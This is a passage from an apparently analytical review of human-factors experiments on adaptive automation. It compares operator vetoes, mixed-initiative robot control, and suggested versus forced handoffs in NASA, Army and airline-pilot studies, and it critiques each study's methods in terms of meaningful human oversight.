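- They could divide the work, answering first on the left side and holding a veto on the right.

Thropp and colleagues then gave 32 other students no choice. Half always answered first, and the other half always had the veto. Performance was measured with d′, a score for how well someone distinguishes targets from non-targets, where zero is no better than guessing. Students without a choice averaged 2.84 on tones and 1.37 on lines, compared with 2.16 and 1.14 for students with a choice.

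Thropp and colleagues conclude that the control people want may not match what they need. They suggest that managing the options took effort, that some students did not realise they needed more help, and that others preferred a less effective way of working. Two problems with the comparison weaken it as evidence against human-initiated control. The researchers compared results across separate experiments without reporting a direct statistical test. The averages for the students with a choice also include their answers without the machine's help, while the averages for the others count only final answers with it.

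The comparison is better controlled among the students without a choice, because the researchers assigned them to their arrangements at random. Those with the veto scored 2.27, against 1.77 for those who answered first. But the students who could choose spent only 41% of their time in the veto arrangement when they had both lines and tones to judge, and 30% when they had only one of these. They would probably have done better by delegating more.

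The students with the veto may have used it badly. By the standard formula, a machine that correctly classifies 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets has a d′ of about 2.56. The students who could overrule this machine averaged less, which suggests that their vetoes removed more correct answers than wrong ones. An overseer can have real power to refuse but lack the second part of meaningful oversight, the ability to judge what to refuse.

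In a study of newer AI aids, *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) start by observing that operators prefer to choose when to use automation but seldom use it appropriately. Airline pilots have likewise said that they prefer to approve a machine's actions before it takes them.

In the experiment by Patton and colleagues, participants gathered evidence about the movements of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they were later free to choose, they did both less, but still performed better than they had without the aid. Patton and colleagues see early practice with a good strategy as a promising form of training. But they compared the free-choice trials with unaided trials, so some or all of the improvement may have come from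 the aid itself rather than the practice.

People's decisions to delegate seem to depend on more than whether they need help. In three experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. How hard the task felt also affected their choices, but its actual difficulty did so only when the differences in difficulty were large. Overconfidence might therefore make an operator both need help and refuse it.

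People's stated trust in a system may not predict how they will use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that the trust 17 military aviators reported did not predict how much they used the automation in a simulation. Greater use was associated with better performance but not with lower workload. These results need not conflict with Patton's, because Patton's dissertation compared trust with self-confidence, while the Army analysis related use to trust alone.

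In *To Use or Not to Use*, an online experiment with 508 people, participants abandoned a useful generative AI tool too early in some conditions and waited too long for it in others, depending on how slow it was. Varying its error rate produced similar mistakes. Letting people choose how much automation reveals about its workings may not help them use it more accurately. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found no improvement over a fixed setting.

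These findings weaken the argument for relying on operators' choices, but they do not show that software would choose better. The veto worked better for Thropp's students partly because the machine's accuracy stayed at 90% throughout and the researchers knew this in advance. Someone supervising drones in bad weather may not know how accurate the automation is, and the designers of an automatic trigger may not have known either. Where reliability is known and stable, a fixed arrangement may be better than letting either the operator or the software decide.

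### A robot that can take the controls, or give them back

Mixed initiative lets either the operator or the machine make the switch, with the aim of combining the advantages of both schemes. Researchers at the University of Birmingham tested it on a simulated rescue robot with two modes: either the operator drove the robot with a joypad, or the operator clicked a point on a map and the robot drove itself there.

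Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, describe how the software decides when to switch:

1. The operator gives the robot a destination.
2. A navigation planner works out how fast the robot should be moving towards it if nothing is going wrong.
3. The software compares this with the robot's actual speed. The difference is the "goal-directed motion error".
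4. The software uses the error to infer whether a change of mode would help and, if so, makes the switch. The researchers tuned this step on data from earlier experiments, in which operators had switched modes to improve performance.

If an operator looks away to describe a victim's position to the rescue team, for example, the robot may stop. The error then grows, and the software can take over the driving. If a faulty sensor makes the robot hesitate while it is driving itself, the same error measurement can trigger the software to return control to the operator.

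But the error shows only that the robot is making poor progress, not why. An operator who stops on purpose to look at something in the rubble could produce the same error as one who is distracted.

Twenty people drove the robot through a simulated disaster site of about 24 by 24 metres to find a victim, and then drove it back. Ten had mixed initiative, and for the other ten only the operator could switch modes. On each run, the researchers added 30 seconds of noise to the robot's laser sensor, which made the robot worse at driving itself. At another point, they gave the participant 30 seconds of puzzles about rotated shapes and told them to put these ahead of driving. Whenever the mode changed, the system sounded the alarm that aircraft use when an autopilot disconnects, named the new mode in a synthetic voice, and showed a notice on the screen.

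*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) reports that participants navigated equally well whether only the operator could switch the robot's modes or the software could switch them too (mixed initiative). With ten participants per group, the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit from letting the software switch. The software may also have had little opportunity to help, because participants already kept the robot in its self-driving mode for most of the task, 80% of the time with operator-only switching and 77% with mixed initiative.

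The experiment also left out the hardest case for this kind of system, in which the robot is failing while the operator is busy with something more urgent. The researchers made sure that the sensor noise and the puzzles never overlapped. In a real rescue, the software might return control to an operator who was unable to take it.

### Training, trust and locus of control

All participants trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete a practice course without a collision before starting. They were still improving after five runs, about an hour and a quarter into the experiment, and they switched modes less as they gained experience. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin point out that many studies of robot control choose the length of training arbitrarily, so differences between control schemes may partly reflect how quickly people learn them. An experienced operator might benefit more from mixed initiative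 than these participants did, or might need it less.

After each run, participants rated their trust in the robot, their self-confidence, and how well they and the robot understood each other's intentions. With mixed initiative, all three ratings rose significantly between the first run and the fifth. On a five-point scale, trust went from 4.6 to 4.9, self-confidence from 3.75 to 4.5, and understanding from 4.15 to 4.8. With operator-only switching, none of the changes was significant.

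Ratings in the operator-only group also rose, from 4.35 to 4.55 for trust and from 4.25 to 4.7 for understanding, and the two groups' overall averages did not differ significantly. The results therefore don't establish that people come to trust a robot more when it can take the initiative. The understanding ratings measure how well participants felt they understood the robot, and the researchers did not test whether participants could predict its next switch.

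Chiou and colleagues also measured locus of control, the degree to which people believe that what happens to them depends on their own actions (an internal locus) rather than on luck or powerful others (an external locus). People with a strongly internal locus might be expected to dislike handing over control, and they did trust the robot less when only the operator could switch modes. There was no such relationship with mixed initiative, and locus of control did not predict how long people in either group let the robot drive itself. All 20 participants had an average or internal locus, so the experiment cannot show how people with an external one would behave.

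### When operator and robot disagree

Under mixed initiative, the operator and the software can repeatedly take control from each other, a problem the other schemes avoid. Suppose the operator stops the robot to examine some rubble. The software detects poor progress and starts the robot driving again. The operator switches it back to manual and stops, and the software again detects poor progress and takes over. Because both have the authority to switch, nothing in the scheme ends the exchange. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin tried the controller on a physical robot and, in work published in 2021, identified this conflict for control as one of the main challenges for mixed initiative.

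Some operators may be more prone to such conflicts than others. Chiou and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Acharya and colleagues in which robots continuously blended human and machine commands. Operators with a strongly internal locus of control gave the most commands, and a high percentage of these conflicted with the robot's. But in the Birmingham experiment, locus of control did not predict how often operators switched modes.

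Shared understanding with the robot seemed to matter more. Among the ten people with mixed initiative, those who reported better understanding switched modes less often (a correlation of −0.66) and finished faster (−0.72). Chiou and colleagues take this as evidence that people who understand the system use it more efficiently. But having to keep correcting the robot could also make people feel that it misunderstands them.

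The alarm and the voice gave operators a good chance of knowing who was driving, which is the first condition for meaningful oversight. The third condition, being able to refuse or reverse a change, is harder to meet under these rules. An operator can undo any switch the software makes, but the software can then switch control back. A designer could let the operator's choice stand for a set time, or until the operator releases it. This would give the operator the final decision, but a distracted operator could then block the help that mixed initiative is meant to provide.

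## The machine suggests, the human switches: NASA and US Army experiments

A busy operator may forget to ask for help, and a machine that helps without asking may compete with the operator for control. The machine could avoid both problems by proposing a handoff when one would be useful and leaving the operator to decide whether to make the switch. This applies management by consent to the handoff. It should also remove most of the burden that Bailey and colleagues found in the spacebar experiment, because the operator no longer has to keep checking whether it is time to delegate.

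Researchers working for NASA, at North Carolina State University and for the US Army have compared having the machine suggest a switch in authority with having it make the switch by itself.

### Who takes the gauges, and who takes them back

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports two experiments run for NASA at Bradley University in Illinois. In experiment 1, 17 students managed an imaginary water system. Their main task was to keep two reservoirs between 25 and 75 units while water drained out at unpredictable moments. They also had to press a key whenever one of four gauges rose above 75, and click on a bar each time it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauge task.

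Montgomery compared three ways of deciding when it did so:

- The student made every switch, in both directions, by pressing a key.
- The computer took the gauges when the student's performance slipped, and the student decided when to take them back.
- The computer took the gauges and also gave them back when performance recovered.

When the computer did the switching, it signaled each change with a tone and a label on the screen. Montgomery tried two triggers. One used only the reservoir levels, and the other also responded to slow clicks on the red bar and to a gauge error rate above 10%. The table averages the results for the two triggers.

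| Average result | Student switches both ways | Computer takes, student takes back | Computer switches both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen updates with the gauges automated | 18.7 | 52.9 | 30.1 |
| High gauge readings reset correctly | 86% | 92.5% | 86.9% |
| Mode errors per 100 automated updates | 1.4 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| Points earned | 1,714 | 1,469 | 1,588 |
| Points with credit for the computer's gauge work | 1,872 | 1,901 | 1,860 |

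Montgomery concludes that students performed best when the computer used the fuller trigger to take over the gauges and the students took them back themselves. With this arrangement, they reset 95% of the high readings, compared with 86% when they did all the switching, and clicked the red bar about an eighth of a second sooner. But they controlled the reservoirs no better, even though this was their main task and the computer had freed them to focus on it.

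They also earned the fewest points, an average of 1,367, partly because the scoring rewarded students only for gauges they reset themselves. When Montgomery added an estimate of the computer's share, the differences between the arrangements mostly disappeared.

The 95% score also reflects heavy use of automation. The fuller trigger took the gauges away whenever a student was missing too many readings, so students may have kept them mainly during easier stretches.

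The amount of automation is striking because Montgomery had told the students that they could earn more by keeping the gauges. The students could take the gauges back at any time, yet the computer held them nearly three times as long as when students did all the switching. Perhaps the students were slow to take them back, or the computer kept taking them again. In either case, the right to reverse a handoff did not stop authority from drifting towards the machine. Authority had drifted the same way under the Air Force's first performance rule for drones.

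### Pressing keys for a task the computer holds

Montgomery counted a mode error whenever a student pressed a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges. This happened about once in 70 screen updates when students did all the switching, about once in 16 when the computer took the gauges and the student took them back, and about once in 11 when the computer switched in both directions. Because these are rates, the longer periods of automation cannot by themselves explain the difference.

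Montgomery suggests that students became confused because the computer told them about a switch instead of involving them in it. Montgomery considers it less likely that frequent switching made it hard to keep track, because the trigger based on reservoir levels alone should have caused more switching back and forth but did not cause significantly more errors. However, the report gives no count of the switches, and Montgomery recommends further study.

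Some of these errors may have been harmless. For example, a student who was already reaching for a key when the computer took over would have made a "mode error" but been confused only briefly, if at all. In real work, the opposite mistake, ignoring a gauge in the belief that the computer is monitoring it, is often more dangerous. Montgomery's count leaves out that mistake, which would show up only as a missed reading.

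### A tone instead of a takeover

In experiment 2, Montgomery let the computer propose a switch in either direction. It sounded a tone when a change was due, and the student made the change by pressing the key. Eighteen students worked with this arrangement and two others. In one, the students controlled all switching themselves. In the other, the computer took over the gauges but left the student to take them back.

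Montgomery's conclusion that involving the student reduced mode errors depends on comparing the two experiments. In experiment 1, students made significantly more errors when the computer switched in both directions than when it only took the gauges. In experiment 2, students who received prompts in both directions did not make significantly more errors than students whose computer only took the gauges. Montgomery infers that the prompts had removed the extra errors.

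This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Experiment 2 had no condition in which the computer switched in both directions without the student, so Montgomery could not compare that arrangement with prompts in the same experiment. With 18 participants, the two error rates could also have differed without the difference being statistically significant. The reservoirs drained somewhat differently in the two experiments, which may have affected how confused the students became.

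The lowest error rate, 1.1 per 100 updates, again came from students who did all the switching themselves, although the differences between the methods were significant only when the reservoirs were harder to control. If pressing the key were enough to keep people aware of who was in charge of the gauges, students who were prompted to press it should have done about as well. Someone who presses a key in response to a tone may remember the change less well than someone who chose when to switch.

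Prompted students used automation for an average of 39 updates, compared with 20 when they switched without prompts and 63 when the computer took the gauges itself. They reset 89.5% of high readings, compared with 86% without prompts and 95.1% when the computer took the gauges. So the prompts got students to accept more help than they would have sought. But the computer also prompted them to take the gauges back, which would have reduced their use of automation. Montgomery does not report how often students followed a prompt, so we can't tell from the average how freely they refused.

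Refusing was also slightly unpleasant. A student could refuse only by not pressing the key. If performance remained poor, the signals continued and the label on the screen changed from white to blue, then green, yellow and red. This makes sense as a reminder for someone who missed the first tone, but it also pressures someone who heard it and decided against the switch to change their mind.

Experiment 2 also tested how quickly the computer should react. Under one rule, it acted or sounded the tone as soon as performance crossed a threshold. Under another, it waited until performance had continued to decline for two screen updates. Waiting reduced the use of automation from 57 updates to 45 and raised the average score from 1,377 points to 1,577. Students' gauge accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 91.5%, and they made fewer mode errors at the easier of the two difficulty levels. The short delay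 seems to have spared students some unnecessary handoffs, which would matter even more for a system that interrupts people to ask.

### Suggestions and orders in simulated air traffic control

Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared suggested handoffs with computer-ordered ones more directly. Forty people new to the task directed simulated air traffic while also watching a gauge. Their performance on the gauge served as a measure of workload, and the computer used that measure to suggest handoffs in one trial and impose them in the other.

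Participants worked with one of four kinds of automation or, in a control group, with none. The automation helped them gather information, analyse it, make decisions or carry out actions. Thirty-two participants probably had automation, if Clamann divided the groups equally. Clamann expected suggestions to work badly when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, because considering whether to accept them would add to work that already required a lot of thought.

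During automated periods, participants directed traffic significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. The advantage did not depend significantly on the kind of automation. Clamann's abstract does not give the size of the difference, so it is hard to say how much a designer would gain by having the computer suggest automation rather than impose it.

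The comparison may also be biased in favour of suggestions. With imposed handoffs, the automated periods covered every time the computer detected a need for help, but with suggestions they covered only the times the participant agreed. Participants may have accepted help when they had the attention to use it well and ignored the suggestion when they were struggling. Comparing whole trials, including the periods after a refused suggestion, would test the scheme better.

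An experiment from the same laboratory shows how a person's agreement could matter. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), the computer imposed every handoff without warning. It turned automation on when a student's gauge score fell one standard deviation below the average from practice, and off again when the score rose one standard deviation above it. The rule was based on the assumption that automation would free people to watch the gauge.

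For one group, the automation was a table listing each aircraft's type, direction, speed and distance, along with any risk of collision. Students in this group monitored the gauge less well when the table was on screen, probably because reading it took time. The table could then stay on screen because their scores were too low to trigger its removal. Kaber and colleagues conclude that the strategy was ineffective for managing workload with this kind of automation.

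A student who could refuse or close the table might have escaped this loop, although the experiment does not show that students would have noticed the table was slowing them down. It does show that a rule triggered by overload can make the overload worse, and when handoffs are imposed, the person receiving them cannot correct the rule.

### Army pilots and a computer that estimates workload

The most detailed comparison comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which also produced the 2024 review of cockpit automation. For the November 2025 report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots used a version of the usual desktop simulation with four tasks: tracking, managing fuel, responding to warning lights, and setting radio frequencies when they heard their call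 sign.

The computer could take over any of the four tasks. It decided when to do so by estimating workload from the task demands, without measuring the pilot's state. The researchers had worked out a workload score for each of the 192 possible combinations of demands, and the software used these scores to estimate workload over the previous ten seconds and predict it for the next five. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software picked a task to give back to the pilot.

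Each pilot completed four ten-minute blocks, which combined two kinds of handoff with two kinds of display. With suggested handoffs, an on-screen switch turned red to suggest automating the task or green to suggest that the pilot take it back, and the pilot decided whether to accept. With forced handoffs, the software moved the task and the pilot could not prevent or reverse this. The sparse display had only the switches. The detailed display added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a handoff, and it gave pilots some influence over how the automation made decisions.

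The researchers set the automation to perform at about 80% on most tasks and 85% on tracking, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better. Handing over a task was therefore not always a good idea, which made the choice more realistic than it would have been with perfect automation.

| Average result | Sparse display, forced | Sparse display, suggested | Detailed display, forced | Detailed display, suggested |
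|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that suggested handoffs with a sparse display worked best, and they recommend this combination as the default for Army aircraft, with forced handoffs only for emergencies. The results support that default better than they support limiting forced handoffs to emergencies.

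### Asking did not add noticeable workload

The researchers expected suggestions to reduce workload, but recognised that having to consider each one might increase it. They found no reliable effect in either direction. The average NASA-TLX rating was 60.8 with suggestions and 61.6 with forced handoffs, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five (p = .205).

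That is encouraging after the spacebar experiment. But the Army study had no condition in which pilots decided without prompts, so it cannot confirm that prompts remove the burden of deciding. The pilots were also more experienced than the NASA undergraduates, and their automation did not expire after ten seconds.

Radio work was much better with suggestions, scoring an average of 69 across the two displays, compared with 44 with forced handoffs. This was the clearest difference in performance between the two methods. Vogl and colleagues think forced handoffs disrupted coordination. With suggestions, a pilot halfway through setting a frequency might well finish before accepting a handoff, whereas with forced handoffs the software could take or return the radio in the middle of a message. The report does not break down the errors by when they occurred, so this explanation remains a guess.

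### What the comprehension questions measured

The researchers tested situation awareness with the usual surprise freezes. Comprehension scores were higher with suggestions, at 0.85 against 0.70 on the sparse display and 0.82 against 0.57 on the detailed one. Handoff method had a stronger effect on comprehension than on any other single measure of awareness.

Higher comprehension scores do not necessarily mean that pilots understood the flight better. Vogl and colleagues give only one example of a comprehension question, which asked pilots which tasks the automation had performed at any point in the previous round. Pilots who had flipped the switches themselves would have an obvious advantage in answering it. The report does not list the other questions or give separate scores for them, so it is unclear how much of the gap this advantage explains.

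Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, asked eight people about the aircraft that most needed their attention each time the simulation froze. Comprehension was slightly lower with automation on than during manual periods, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .062). These questions test whether controllers understand the traffic, while the Army's example tests whether pilots know which tasks the machine has been doing.

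That is the first condition for meaningful oversight. The Army result also agrees with Montgomery's count of mode errors, though the studies measured different things. Montgomery counted the times students acted on tasks they no longer held, while the Army study asked pilots to report which tasks had changed hands.

The Army result is weaker without a yoked control, which would have matched the number of handoffs under each method. Pilots may have accepted only some of the suggestions, while every forced handoff took place. If forced handoffs were more frequent, pilots had more changes to remember as well as less involvement in making them. The report does not include a count of the handoffs under each method.

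Pilots scored lower on perception, the most basic part of situation awareness, with suggested handoffs than with forced ones. The scores were 0.51 and 0.62 on the sparse display, and 0.60 and 0.66 on the detailed one, a statistically significant difference. Perception here means noticing, for example, which warning lights are on. Considering a suggestion may briefly take a pilot's eyes off the instruments, or pilots may have relaxed once they had chosen to delegate. Suggestions with the sparse display, the combination Vogl and colleagues recommend for the best awareness, had the lowest perception score of the four.

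### Did explaining the automation make things worse?

Vogl and colleagues predicted that the detailed display would reduce workload and improve awareness by showing pilots why the automation acted. They conclude that it increased workload and reduced awareness, but the scores in their report contradict much of this conclusion.

The clearest contradiction concerns projection, the ability to anticipate what will happen next. Vogl and colleagues write in their summary that the sparse display improved it, but the average scores were 0.21 and 0.36 with the sparse display, and 0.72 and 0.54 with the detailed one. The detailed display's advantage was large and statistically significant.

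However, it may not mean much for flying. The example projection question is how many seconds remain until the next request for a workload rating. These requests came every 30 seconds, so a good answer depends as much on a sense of time as on understanding the aircraft or the automation.

The claim about workload has a similar problem. Pilots' average NASA-TLX ratings were nearly the same with the sparse display (61.4) and the detailed one (61.0). The researchers based their conclusion on a combined analysis of ten measures, in which multitasking efficiency had a large influence. They had reversed the sign of the efficiency scores so that a higher number would mean more workload on every measure. With the signs restored, efficiency was 0.62 and 0.64 with the sparse display and 0.76 and 0.83 with the detailed one, so by the researchers' own definition, pilots multitasked better with the additional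 information.

They also responded slightly better to the warning lights, although Vogl and colleagues write that the detailed display made responses worse. The most likely explanation is that the researchers misread the reversed scores. The published table may instead contain an error, but then it could not support their conclusion either.

Vogl and colleagues also report that a statistical classifier given the workload measures correctly identified which display a pilot had used 97% of the time. The displays therefore affected the measures differently, but this result doesn't show which display made the work harder, because a classifier would do equally well if the detailed display had made the work easier.

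The claim that the detailed display reduced comprehension has better support, at least with forced handoffs. Pilots who saw the workload estimate and its limits, but could not control the switches, had the lowest comprehension score, 0.57. When the machine suggested handoffs instead, scores were nearly equal for the two displays, at 0.82 and 0.85. So explaining the automation did not make up for taking control of the switches away from the pilots. Perhaps they spent time reading about why a handoff might occur and missed the small change on the screen when it did.

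The panel also let pilots adjust how the automation made its decisions, which gave them an extra job and some indirect control over handoffs. An experiment on explanation alone would have left out those controls. A graph of estimated workload is also only one kind of explanation. A pilot deciding whether to accept a suggestion might find a short message more useful, such as one saying that the automation makes errors on about a fifth of radio calls.

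This study therefore gives little support to the recommendation to use sparse displays by default. There are other reasons to keep displays simple. For example, Kaber and colleagues found that people watched their gauge less well when a table of aircraft data was on the screen. But the Army's workload result is not a good enough reason to remove information about a proposed handoff.

### When less looking counts as trust

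Vogl and colleagues also conclude that suggestions improved trust. They combined questionnaires with measures of how much pilots used the automation and how much they looked at the tasks it was doing. The handoff method had a significant effect on the combined result, but not on either questionnaire score or on the use of automation.

The only individual measure that differed significantly was how much pilots looked at the fuel task while it was automated. The figure was 12% to 14% with suggested handoffs. With forced handoffs, it was 18% on the sparse display and 33% on the detailed one. The researchers counted less looking as more trust. They thought pilots who had agreed to a handoff felt able to leave the automation alone, while the others kept checking it.

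The same eye movements could have other explanations. Under forced handoffs, the computer could return the fuel task at any moment, so pilots may have watched the tanks to be better prepared. Looking may also have been the easiest way to check whether the computer still had the task. Either way, the pilots would have been responding sensibly to a lack of control, however competent they thought the automation was.

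Looking less is not necessarily good, either. An overseer has reason to check automation that is 80% reliable, and one who stops may be complacent. Vogl and colleagues describe the pattern as better calibrated trust. To support that, the study would need to show that pilots looked less when the automation was doing well and more when it was making mistakes, but it kept reliability constant and did not test this.

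### The missing veto

In the forced condition, the computer made the switch and the pilot could not refuse or undo it. The better results with suggestions could therefore come from pilots making the switch by hand, from knowing they could refuse, or from both. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the study compared level 5 with a system at about level 7. It did not test level 6, which gives the human a limited time to veto the computer's action.

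Testing an override would help separate these explanations. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (Li, Sarter and colleagues, 2013) describes an arrangement in which the system normally chooses the level of automation, but the operator can overrule it. If pilots with an override kept track of who held each task as well as pilots who approved every handoff did, designers could drop the approval step. If they did worse, the act of switching itself would seem to matter.

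For now, Montgomery's mode errors and the Army's comprehension scores are reasonable evidence that people keep better track of who holds which task when they make the switch themselves. Clamann's result suggests that asking the person first need not harm performance and may improve it. People can get these benefits without judging the suggestions well. A pilot who flips every switch that turns red could correctly answer that the computer now has the radio, even if handing it over was a mistake. Airline pilots have similarly approved a machine's plans without detecting the faults in them.

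To test judgment, an experimenter would have to mix good suggestions with bad ones and see whether people could tell them apart. The Army's simulator would suit such a test because its automation was imperfect and experienced pilots could sometimes have done better. But Vogl and colleagues do not report how many suggestions the pilots declined, or whether they were right to.

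## Airline pilots asked to approve the machine's plans

The Army study did not report whether pilots could recognise a bad suggestion, but an earlier experiment with airline pilots tested this. Wesley Olson, a US Air Force officer, ran it with his doctoral supervisor, Nadine Sarter. The pilots approved plans rather than handoffs of authority. A controller sent an instruction, the automation worked out how to follow it, and the pilot decided whether to go ahead. The two kinds of approval overlap, because approving a plan can give the machine authority the pilot did not mean to hand over.

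### Pilots preferred to be asked

Olson and Sarter had earlier surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mainly citing control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

If a pilot lets the machine do a minor task without approval, a mistake will do little harm. Giving up approval under pressure is riskier, because a busy pilot is also less likely to notice a plan that should be stopped. But a pilot with no time to answer may need the machine to act anyway.

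The pilots had reason to want a say, since automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point. Many also said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites related research on the difficulty of overriding, in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported involved reprogramming the automation, not taking manual control. A pilot may be able to reject a plan with one press but still have to work out and enter a better one while the aircraft descends.

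### Eight descents, each with a conflict

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. During each descent, the pilots responded to a series of clearances, which are controllers' instructions assigning routes, altitudes and runways. The researchers were interested in data link, which sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages instead of by voice and lets software load them straight into the aircraft's computers.

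Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot had to notice to refuse the plan or intervene. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a regulation or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unexpected or undesirable way.

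Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Pilots on airline flights may do even worse than those in the experiment. Every descent in the experiment included a conflict, which is far more than pilots normally meet, so participants who caught an early one had reason to check later descents more carefully. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it does not show that management by exception would have worked better.

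### A runway change that deletes an altitude limit

Olson describes a feature of the 757's flight computer that shows how an approval can go wrong. Suppose a controller has told the crew to cross a point on their route at 10,000 feet, and the computer has stored this limit. The controller then moves the flight to a nearby parallel runway.

When the pilot selects the new runway, the computer prepares a revised route and deletes every altitude limit on the descent. Its designers chose this because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which makes the old limits useless. But the computer cannot distinguish a reversal from a sidestep to a parallel runway, and it has no way to prompt the pilot for that information.

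The pilot confirms that the new runway is in the plan and approves. The aircraft now descends without the limit and may not cross the point at 10,000 feet, as the controller still expects it to. Olson reports that pilots often miss the deletion because they do not check for it.

The pilot in this example meant to let the computer change the runway, but did not know that approving the plan also let the computer discard the controller's altitude instruction.

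### Why pilots miss the extra action

According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all their instruments in turn and instead check particular readings to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect. This saves effort, but what they notice depends on what they thought to look for.

A pilot can confirm every expected change and still miss an unexpected one. Checking that the computer has loaded the new runway would reveal a missing runway, but not that the computer had also deleted the altitude limits.

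To catch an extra action, the pilot must know the automation well enough to predict the action or have a display that draws attention to it. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, says pilots missed the conflicts because they could not form the right expectations and because the automation gave poor feedback about its goals and actions.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data-link system, so detection did not improve steadily with experience. Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet seen enough in service to make up for it.

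Pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, probably because they saw less reason to question a clearance. Pilots with low trust in the automation were also worse at it, which is more surprising because distrustful pilots might be expected to check more carefully. Perhaps they had used the automation less and knew less about what it might do.

A second pilot is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors, because both pilots understood the situation and the automation in similar ways. If both pilots expect only a runway change, both may miss the deleted limits.

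### What a better display could do

Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the flight-computer page containing the information they needed still failed to detect the error. Olson blames the page's cluttered layout and similar-looking numbers. Other pilots may never have opened the page. The computer stores far more than it can show at once, so a pilot has to realise that a piece of information matters and then remember where to find it.

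The experiment also compared text with graphic displays. Olson's summary of the results lists time pressure, trust and the type of conflict as contributors to poor detection, but not the type of display. That gives little reason to think that showing a clearance graphically is enough for pilots to detect conflicts. A map of the new route would help with the runway change only if it also showed that the altitude limits had gone.

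Olson recommends using colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to important changes, and showing why the automation is acting as well as what it is doing. For the runway change, the computer could highlight the deleted limits and show that it removes them whenever the runway changes. The pilot could then notice the deletion without having predicted it. This benefit follows from Olson's explanation of the errors, but the experiment did not test such a display.

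### When software enters the instruction

Olson and Sarter also studied software that loads a clearance into the flight computer and autopilot controls. Pilots using it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them.

When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of these pilots were slow to respond or tried to fix the wrong problem. For example, they looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was correctly following a bad instruction. Entering an altitude by hand may give a pilot another chance to compare it with the altimeter.

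Automatic loading still has advantages over having pilots type everything. Typing errors often cause departures from controllers' instructions, and automatic loading could prevent many of them. It may also give pilots more time to think about the flight as a whole. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, had earlier sent pilots unacceptable clearances over data link to see whether they would catch them. Olson cites their research to suggest that automation may improve pilots' awareness of their general route and nearby hazards by freeing them from the details of controlling the aircraft.

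A designer could try to keep both benefits by having software load the clearance but asking the pilot to confirm the altitude change, with the current and assigned altitudes shown side by side. The impossible descent would then be easy to see. The runway change would need a different check, because the new runway is correct and the problem is elsewhere in the plan.

### Consent given and consent informed

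A pilot consents to a plan by approving it, but that consent is informed only if the pilot knows what the automation will do and can judge whether it fits the clearance, the rules and the state of the aircraft. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study could give or refuse consent throughout, but when they missed a conflict, their consent was uninformed.

In the runway example, the pilot knows that the computer is managing the route but not that it is about to remove the altitude limits. This fails the first two conditions for meaningful oversight, because the pilot does not fully know what authority the machine holds and cannot judge a change they have not noticed. The pilot can refuse the plan, but that power is no use here for the same reason. They could still restore the limits after approving the plan, but only if they notice the deletion before the aircraft reaches that point on the route.

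Uninformed approval also creates a problem of responsibility. Olson describes a "double bind" in which an operator is responsible for a system but lacks the authority to take every action needed to control it. The pilot who approves the runway change has the authority, at least formally, but appears responsible for a decision they did not know they were making. People who routinely approve a coding agent's commands without reading them can end up in a similar position.

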